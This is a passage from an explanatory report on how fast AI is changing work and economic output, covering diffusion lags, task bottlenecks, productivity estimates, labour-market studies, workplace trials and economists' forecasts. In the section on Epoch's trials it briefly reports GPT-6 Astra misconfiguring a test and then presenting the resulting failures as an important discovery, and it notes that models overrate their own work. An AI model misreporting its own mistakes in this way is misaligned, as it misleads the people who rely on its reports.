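Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, so their findings don't rest on one memorably slow case. They inferred when each technology reached a country by fitting a model of economic growth to records of its later use. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, an estimate they later revised to 45. The delays were shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

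The slowest cases took much longer. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) cites two from later research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. Mechanical spindles, which the researchers date to 1779, had a mean lag of 130 years, and a type of ship they date to 1788 had a mean lag of 110. The research also separates how late a technology arrives from how intensively people use it after that. Over two centuries, the lags of poor countries moved closer to those of rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Late arrival explains a considerable part of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

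*How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the data to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones and renewable energy, in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, and developing economies use the technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

Intensity of use matters more than the adoption lag to whether capability settles the outcome. If every country eventually used a technology to the same extent, capability could still settle incomes, just a few decades later. A lasting gap in intensity is much harder to reconcile with that view. However, these are estimates from a model, and they do not show why the gaps exist. A country might use few tractors because its laws discourage farmers from buying them, or because it is poor for some other reason and can't afford the fuel. Both causes lie outside the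 tractor, but changing the law would be enough to close the gap only in the first case.

### Bottlenecks, with the arithmetic

Some delays would remain even if every firm wanted AI and knew how to use it. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts documents twice as fast but will not finish twice as many cases, because the lawyer still has to meet clients and wait for reviews and court dates.

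How much bottlenecks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily producers switch to a task when its relative price falls. An elasticity of one half means that when a task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to the others, producers increase their relative use of it by only about 5 per cent. They therefore spend less on it in total, and the tasks that stayed expensive take up more of the budget.

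Let $x_i$ be the amount of task $i$, measured so that every task starts at 1, and let $a_i$ be that task's initial share of costs. With an elasticity of one half, a standard formula for output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\sum_i a_i / x_i}$$

The shares add up to one, so output also starts at 1. Now suppose AI multiplies the amount of some tasks by $A$. Together those tasks make up a share $s$ of costs, and the amounts of all the others stay the same. Output becomes

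$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{s}{A} + (1-s)}$$

As the tasks become free and $A$ grows without limit, $s/A$ approaches zero, so output can rise by a factor of at most $1/(1-s)$.

If AI makes half of all work ten times as plentiful and the other half doesn't change, output rises by 82 per cent. Making the first half unlimited would only double output, so improving AI beyond the tenfold gain adds little while the other half stays the same.

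But if the people who used to do the free tasks could all move into the remaining work, and were as good at it as the people already there, the limit would rise to $1/(1-s)^2$.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Limit if the other tasks stay the same | Limit if freed workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
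| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so on the more cautious assumption an infinite supply of software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. Each extra percentage point matters much more at the other end of the table, where going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the cautious limit from ten times to a hundred. Retraining takes time, so the middle column is a better guide to the early years and the right-hand column to the later ones.

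The result also depends heavily on setting the elasticity at one half. For any elasticity $\sigma$ below one, the cautious limit is $(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. Making half of all tasks free would raise output by only 26 per cent with an elasticity of one quarter, but sixteenfold with an elasticity of 0.8. At an elasticity of one or more there is no limit. Two people who agree on what AI can do may therefore disagree greatly about growth because they assume different elasticities.

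### Jones on weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls these bottlenecks weak links. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he takes seriously the possibility that machines will eventually perform every task a person can, and thinks growth may well accelerate as a result, above the fairly steady 2 per cent a year at which the American economy has grown for about 150 years. But he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is plainly not 100 million times as productive, because people still decide which matrix to invert, however quickly the computer inverts it. Large gains will therefore not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which corresponds to the bottom rows of the table.

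Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to estimate how long that might take by studying past automation in the American economy. They found that, at the level of individual tasks, the productivity of machines had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Firms gain from automation by moving tasks from people, whose productivity grows slowly, to machines, whose productivity grows quickly. Jones and Tonetti then projected forward a model in which firms and researchers automate both the production of goods and the search for new ideas. In an early draft, they found that output would be only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. A summary of a talk on the paper from Princeton (2026) says any explosive growth would be about 75 years away, and suggests that people might use the time to deal with inequality, politics and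 the dangers of AI.

A projection fitted to past automation may be a poor guide if future automation is much faster, and critics have raised this objection. Jones and Tonetti also ran faster scenarios. In the fastest, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, mostly because machines could take over tasks earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones and Tonetti's own scenarios are far apart. An economy 4 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been is barely distinguishable from an ordinary one, while an economy growing at 13 per cent a year doubles in under six years.

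Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the wider disagreement largely to whether people see weak links as serious constraints. That seems right, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks can matter less if automation happens quickly. If machines could do every task, including the slow ones, no human bottleneck would be left, and it would hardly matter how poorly one task substitutes for another.

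Narayanan doubts that this will happen soon. In a 2026 note, he argues that people can hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and that they will keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. Companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need software engineers and, by his account, ship software only moderately faster. However, some of that work may be hard for people to specify but not hard for a machine to learn. Whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks is a separate dispute.

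### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate

The most cited low estimate of AI's economic effect comes from a simpler calculation. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up to gains for the whole. If AI works by making existing tasks cheaper, then

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving on them}$$

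Productivity here means total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI could profitably perform only about 5 per cent of tasks within ten years, according to MIT Sloan. He expected this to raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over the decade, which implies an average saving of about 13 per cent on those tasks. GDP would rise by slightly more, perhaps 1 per cent, because higher productivity also encourages investment.

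For small changes, this method gives the same answer as the bottleneck formula. If AI makes 5 per cent of tasks 13 per cent cheaper, both give a gain of about two thirds of 1 per cent. Bottlenecks hardly matter when the share of tasks is so small, so the low result comes from the low inputs.

Acemoglu took his inputs from existing research on which tasks AI might affect and how much time or money early tools had saved. The main objection to his estimate is that it allows ten years for firms to adopt AI but assumes no further progress in AI itself. If better systems could profitably do 30 per cent of tasks and save 40 per cent on each, the same multiplication would give 12 per cent, about eighteen times the original figure. AI did improve a great deal after 2024, so the published number is best read as an estimate of what the AI of that time would do over ten years.

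*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four channels through which Acemoglu allows AI to affect productivity, including taking over more tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. His equation captures these effects only as savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out gains such as a medicine that nobody could have made before.

The objection doesn't invalidate the method. Anyone who expects a much larger gain still has to say which of the two inputs will be larger, and by when. Capability limits both inputs, but the share of tasks also depends on adoption, so a forecast of very capable AI isn't enough to estimate that share.

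### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may also make a successful technology look disappointing for a while. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) note in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology, besides buying equipment, has to develop new processes, products and business models and train people. National accounts record most of the cost of this work but miss much of what it creates.

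Suppose a firm of a hundred workers makes 100 units a year. It buys an AI system and assigns ten workers to redesign the business. The other ninety make 90 units, so measured productivity, or output per worker, falls by 10 per cent. If the new design is worth 10 units, the firm has produced as much as before, but a statistician who counts only what it sells will leave out the design. The next year all hundred workers return to production and, using the new design, make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the true increase is a fifth. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply, roughly in the shape of a J.

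Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American figures for unmeasured investment connected with computers and software. They found that total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware. In 2018 they judged that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

The J-curve shows why flat productivity figures don't prove that AI is doing nothing. It can also be misused to excuse failed investments, because a firm that spends a year on a reorganisation that fails has the same dip in productivity as one that succeeds. Flat figures are therefore equally compatible with hidden investment and wasted money. To tell them apart, researchers need separate evidence that the investment is worth what firms paid for it, or they have to wait for productivity to rise. Even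 when the investment is good, the hidden gains of the early years are mostly assets inside firms, which households can't spend yet.

### Bottlenecks as something people can change

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main argument since 2025 but changed its emphasis. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario and published in Asterisk in November 2025, they still expected gradual, yearly growth like that from earlier technologies. They have been more careful about harm, since the reasons to expect slow growth don't imply that harm will also be slow. In May 2026, they stressed that their speed limits apply to firms and workers, and that attackers do not need to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Jones makes a related point about weak links: when many tasks depend on each other, damaging one can be very costly,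 so a single model that excels at hacking could do great harm even if it has barely made the economy more productive.

They also take the possibility of self-improving AI more seriously. In the 2025 guide they thought researchers were nowhere close to AI that automates AI research, though they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it arrived. In November 2026, with Rishi Bommasani, they announced a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, whose first research question is how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

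The announcement also criticises people who find a bottleneck and stop there. Some technologists predict that superintelligent AI will quickly cure nearly all diseases. A common reply is that clinical trials would still take years, even if AI sped up drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they also want to ask, for example, whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it. Trials are slow partly because seeing a drug's five-year effects takes at least five years, and partly because of rules that a government could rewrite. Two countries with the same AI for finding drugs could therefore give patients the same medicine years apart.

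## What has rapid AI progress done to work and output so far?

By late 2026, the best AI systems could do far more than those whose economic effects researchers had had time to measure. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, scoring above the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In six months, leading models went from struggling to beat a difficult strategy video game to winning over 90 per cent of their attempts at its basic level (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. According to Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 8), the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

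The economy has changed much less, and the clearest change so far comes from building the machines, not from using them.

### Data centres and productivity

American companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or roughly 2.5 per cent of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate that, by the third quarter of 2026, GDP was only about 0.3 per cent higher than it would have been without the boom.

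The effect is small mainly because so much of the equipment is imported. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, and Furman assumes that imports make up three quarters of that. GDP counts only domestic production, so only the remaining quarter, about 0.3 per cent of GDP, adds to it directly. A country that made its own chips could add around four times as much to its GDP with the same spending.

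The stock market boom has had about as large an effect as the building. Together they have raised GDP by 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. But the economy was already close to full employment, so some of the extra demand pushed up interest rates, which discourages investment in areas such as housing. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent.

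These figures leave out any gain from using AI. The model counts only the spending, so it would give the same 0.3 per cent if the data centres stood empty. Furman thinks productivity gains are also beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

American productivity has been growing faster, and economists disagree about why. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported that productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 and that Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, thinks firms are starting to collect the returns on years of hidden investment. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread, so something other than AI probably caused it.

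Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI. However, a small set of industries produced most of the national gain, and adoption explained little of the overall shift. We would expect this pattern if AI were helping a few early adopters, but it does not fit well with the claim that AI already accounts for most of the acceleration in productivity.

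Households may have first noticed AI through higher prices. Demand from data centres has raised the cost of memory chips and other components, and software has become more expensive too. Carollo and colleagues judge that these increases have been large enough to raise headline inflation.

### How many firms and workers use AI, and for how long

About 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Board. In a summary of the note, Gowder adds that more than 20 per cent expected to use it in the first half of 2026.

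Adoption looks much more common in other surveys. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and concluded that adoption was already widespread but shallow. Part of the difference may come from what each survey counts. Suppose only one of ten firms uses AI, and it has a thousand employees while the other nine have five each. Then 10 per cent of firms have adopted AI, but about 96 per cent of workers are at a firm that has.

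The executives said AI had made their firms more productive, but Baslandze and colleagues measured smaller gains than the executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Acemoglu's low estimate from 2024 counted only savings on existing tasks, so if the executives are right, it left out the main source of gains. Higher demand may also help explain why so few firms have cut staff, since a firm that uses AI to win more customers still needs people to serve them.

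Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who regularly survey American workers, estimated that people used generative AI during 5.7 per cent of all working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 per cent the previous November. Workers believed it was saving them time equal to about 1.6 per cent of all working hours. If they had turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would have risen by about 1.6 per cent in the almost three years since ChatGPT came out. An effect of that size is hard to detect in national statistics, because productivity growth can vary by more than that from one year to the next.

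These estimates are more than a year old, and Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has since more than doubled in Epoch's data. It is less clear how much of that increase took place at work.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study three Stanford researchers first released in August 2025. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. They rank occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work language models could do or speed up, and follow employment in each age group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

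A year later, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported revised results that still showed no economy-wide loss of jobs from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and base pay had hardly responded.

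The 19 per cent is a relative figure, and news reports can easily make it sound worse than it is. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. If both groups had started at 100, they would have ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Some of that growth may come from young people who would otherwise have worked in the exposed ones. A graduate who takes a less exposed job instead of becoming a programmer lowers one number and raises the other, so the gap can be larger than the net loss of jobs.

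Several details suggest that AI is involved. Employment of young workers fell behind because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it more as an aid, employment is flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers. Young people also did worse in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models are trained on, while experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Higher interest rates are a weaker explanation than they once were, because the gap kept widening well after rates peaked. The gap also remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded.

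But Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the figures as a description and do not claim that AI caused the whole pattern. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on the choice of statistical method. This is a serious problem because the adjustment is meant to separate the effect of AI from how well each firm is doing.

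Evidence from other studies is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found similar drops in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in both the United States and Britain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which now updates the payroll figures monthly, also describes studies that give the finding less support. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in more exposed sectors up to 2024. Tucker, using government data, found that early-career hiring fell right after ChatGPT's release, but some of the trends may have begun earlier.

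The sharpest contrast is with a Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. Denmark keeps detailed records of everybody's job and pay, so Humlum and Vestergaard could link each worker's answers to their later earnings.

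A Danish study of eleven occupations compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after the chatbots arrived. It also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with those whose employers did not, which helps separate the effect of the chatbots from differences between the people who choose to use them. It found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Users reported saving around 3 per cent of their time, or about an hour of Denmark's standard 37-hour week, but very little of that saving showed up in their pay.

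The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither finds broad displacement or much change in pay. The payroll study's finding is about people at the start of their careers whom firms did not hire. The Danish surveys went to people who already held one of the eleven jobs, so their main comparison is poorly suited to detecting effects on people who never got one. It could also miss an effect on a whole occupation, since adopters and non-adopters would be affected equally.

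The periods differ as well. The Danish results cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, while the American data run to June 2026, by which time firms had AI agents that could carry out long tasks with little help. Denmark might also have protected its young workers better than the United States did. That would be good evidence that capability does not settle who loses from AI, but researchers would first need to compare the same age groups over the same years.

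### Why test scores and useful work come apart

Tests may make the gap between AI's capability and its economic effects look larger than it is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that researchers often design benchmarks to separate new models from older ones, without comparing their output to a competent employee's. Developers may also train models for a particular benchmark, as a school might drill pupils for an exam.

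In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI instead tested six models on eleven of their colleagues' tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt, without human help. Staff then graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a person.

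The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and no model could reliably produce work that Epoch would accept. The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst where the task needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important discovery about the models.

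Newer versions soon followed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 17, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a business using benchmark scores to choose between them would have missed a large difference in their work. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to rely on them to check work.

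An AI system that scores 82 per cent on a test can save much less time than the score suggests. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours. The system drafts it immediately, but the person needs four hours to find the mistakes and three to fix them, so the system saves three hours. A better model cuts the fixing to one hour and saves five. A model so reliable that nobody needs to check its work saves all ten. That last improvement might raise the test score only slightly, but it saves another five hours, as much as all the earlier progress combined.

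This has already happened with one of Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the researchers removed that task from the trial and partly automated it at work. If researchers drop tasks once AI can do them, a trial's results will tend to keep showing failure even as more work is automated. The trial also measures whether AI can replace a person, and a system that can't might still be a very useful assistant.

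In early 2025 METR, a group that tests AI systems, studied how AI assistance affected 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, although they had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

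The uncertainty range was wide, from 2 to 39 per cent longer, and the trial tested that spring's tools on people who already knew their code extremely well. Even so, it gives strong reason to be cautious about workers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them, including those in the Danish and American surveys.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, while newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less, according to METR (2026). Both estimates were compatible with a slowdown of up to 9 per cent. The experiment also no longer measured the speedup reliably. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of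 participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The tasks where AI helped most were probably among those missing, so the true speedup was likely larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it struggled to count the time of people who ran several AI agents at once.

The refusals are strong evidence that working habits had changed, but weaker evidence that productivity had risen, because the developers in the first trial had also been sure that AI was helping them.

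METR has since tried a study design in which every participant uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the study compares two models, it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either one than without AI. A computer can also score the task, and AI does best on tasks of that kind. Still, if one change of model can nearly double the speed of this kind of work, results from early 2025 are a poor guide to the present.

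### Radiology, where the forecast failed

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

The ten years are now up. In the September 2025 Works in Progress article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa found that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, and that in tests some detected particular diseases faster and more accurately than doctors. Yet American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year, and hospitals struggled to fill vacancies. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015.

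Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that the prediction had been too broad. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The correction is fair, but it narrows his forecast to a claim about capability, that machines will read images well. The advice to stop training radiologists also assumes that hospitals will use the machines, that reading images is most of the job, and that the number of scans will not grow much.

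Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI made interpretation instant and everything else took as long per patient as before, each radiologist could handle at most about 56 per cent more patients (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of patients grew by less than that. Doctors may also order more scans if readings become cheaper and faster.

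The models were also less capable than "better than radiologists" implies. Most of the cleared models look for one kind of problem on one kind of image, so a hospital would need dozens to cover an ordinary day's work. Many are less accurate on scans from hospitals whose equipment or patients differ from those in the training data. Radiology is therefore not a clear example of institutions holding back a technology that was ready to use.

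Institutions have still affected whether software replaces a doctor's reading of a scan or only assists with it in a given country. American regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let software report on scans by itself. But in Europe, the company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for a system that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist, though only when it finds no sign of disease.

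### Software, where practice changed quickly

Software developers changed how they work within a few years, and often within months of a better tool appearing. Their firms' output has changed less.

The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records of 300 million pieces of work at 718 firms, including code changes, project tickets and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet. They studied coding assistants, which help a developer write code, and agents, which can carry out a whole task.

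Both made coding more productive, but the gain only partly reached software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review, where a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) similarly reports that developers with AI write much more code but do not release proportionally more new software.

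In a hypothetical team, developers write 100 changes a week and reviewers have time to check 120. If AI doubles the number of changes to 200, the team can still release only 120, so output rises by 20 per cent. If each AI-written change also takes 20 per cent longer to review, the reviewers can check only 100 a week, so output is the same as it was before AI and the queue of unreviewed changes grows.

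The team could move developers from writing code to reviewing it, or let AI check the safer changes. Either would be an organisational change like those that electrified factories needed, though much quicker than putting up a new building. But some of the bottleneck comes from AI's capability, because better code would need fewer revisions. Chen and Stratton allow for this by treating AI as affecting both the quality and the quantity of work.

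Employment also looks different in software than in radiology. The first version of the payroll study found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, while older developers did much better. As with the wider figures, AI may not be the only cause, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

| | Radiology | Software |
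|---|---|---|
| Range of the tools | Mostly one problem on one kind of image | Many kinds of task within a project |
| Checking the result | Another doctor, a biopsy or a later scan | Automatic tests, often within minutes, then review |
| Undoing a mistake | Often impossible once treatment is late or wrong | Often possible by restoring the earlier version |
| Permission to start | A regulator's clearance and a hospital's decision | Often the choice of one developer or team |

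The range of the tools probably explains much of the difference between coding and medical imaging. A coding agent can move from one task to the next, while a lung nodule detector is no use on a knee scan. Code is also easy to check, which helps developers trust a tool and helps AI labs train a better one. These advantages have little to do with hospitals being conservative, and a more general medical system could remove coding's advantage in range.

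Permission and responsibility don't depend only on the machines, since they could vary between two places with the same ones. Even within software, a team writing pacemaker code has to work more like a hospital than like a company building a shopping app. So the contrast comes partly from what the machines can do and partly from what people allow when mistakes are dangerous, though neither case lets us measure how much each contributes.

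### Which findings newer models may have overtaken

The slowdown METR found in early 2025 is the result most likely to be out of date. When METR repeated the study, the results pointed towards a speedup, and the models have improved several times since. The Danish estimate of time savings is older still, and the figure of 5.7 per cent of working hours is probably too low by now. The figure of 18 per cent of firms using AI at the end of 2025 is also out of date, since firms expected to pass 20 per cent within months.

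It is less certain what will happen to the review bottleneck. A model that writes cleaner code would shorten reviews, but one that writes more code would add to the queue, and Epoch's finding that models overrate their own work gives firms a reason to keep people involved. Epoch's scores may also soon be out of date. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points above the previous month's best result, though GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor.

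The national statistics have a different problem, which is that the payroll data end in June 2026, when Fable 5 had only just become available. Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis that month. The figures can be accurate and still reflect almost none of the effects of Fable 5 or anything released after it. Carollo and colleagues think most of the change in the labour market is probably still to come.

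In radiology, newer models could make the finding about narrow tools out of date without changing who may sign a report. A general system that read every kind of scan and drafted the full report would remove much of the technical obstacle to reading scans without a doctor. An American hospital would still need a regulator to clear the system for that use and an insurer willing to pay for the result.

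## Do experts disagree about the technology or about its effects?

Economists who have looked at this record still disagree widely about the next ten or twenty years. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to growth. The lowest is Acemoglu's, at 0.07 percentage points a year. The highest, about 30 points, comes from a model of the world economy built at Epoch AI, but the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect American growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

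Forecasts could vary this much because forecasters expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect similar capabilities but disagree about the economic effects. In October 2025, Cunningham attributed the variation mainly to different expectations about AI, concluding, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues quote this conclusion, but their survey led them to the opposite one. If Cunningham is right, anyone who knew what AI could do in 2035 would have most of what they needed to estimate how fast the economy was growing.

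His list partly supports him. Acemoglu's figure is low because he expects AI to do only about 5 per cent of tasks profitably within ten years. Economists at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank applied his method to Europe and got 0.2 and 0.3 points a year. Korinek and Suh instead assume that AI will be able to do every task within twenty years, and in their model growth reaches about 18 per cent. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also starts from the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek, and the first cause it gives is their disagreement about which jobs AI can automate.

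But some estimates differ even though they assume much the same AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula, read the evidence on its inputs differently, and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his estimate. Economists at the OECD expect gains in several other rich countries to be up to 50 per cent smaller than in the United States and Britain, because those countries have different industries and may adopt AI more slowly. These are disagreements about economics, but they are small compared with the 17-point gap between Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Korinek and Suh's.

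Comparing published forecasts can't show whether experts disagree about the technology or about its effects, because each forecaster chose a level of AI capability and an economic model together. Someone who expects weak AI has no reason to work out what very strong AI would do. To separate the two kinds of disagreement, researchers have to ask the same people about the effects of several levels of AI capability.

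### Forecasts with the level of AI held fixed

METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 AI experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, what would follow if AI progress sped up. A much larger survey by Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and used answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

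Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- With moderate progress, it can do nearly all software jobs of up to five days, write publishable novels and drive anywhere a person can.
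- With rapid progress, it can compete with the best human minds and surpass them. It shortens years of research to months or days and manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can work in any home in the world.

Each respondent estimated the probability of each scenario. They then forecast the economy as they expected it to turn out, and again assuming each scenario came true. The economists' average probabilities were 39 per cent for slow progress, 47 per cent for moderate and 14 per cent for rapid. Their median forecasts were as follows.

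| | Latest figure | 2030, as expected | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, as expected | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth over five years | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The typical economist thinks AI will probably improve a great deal but growth will barely change. Even if AI surpasses the best people by 2030, they expect growth of only 3.5 per cent twenty years later. That is faster than the United States has grown over most recent decades, and would make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than the economists actually expect, but it is far below 18 per cent. In their written explanations, the economists most often mentioned slow diffusion.

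The AI experts' forecasts were similar. They expected growth of 3.7 per cent by 2030 with rapid progress and 5.3 per cent by 2050. No group forecast anything close to the explosive growth in some published models, and forecasts varied more within each group than between groups.

### The variance decomposition

Karger and colleagues measured the spread in these forecasts as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They divided it into parts to find out how much comes from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about its effects.

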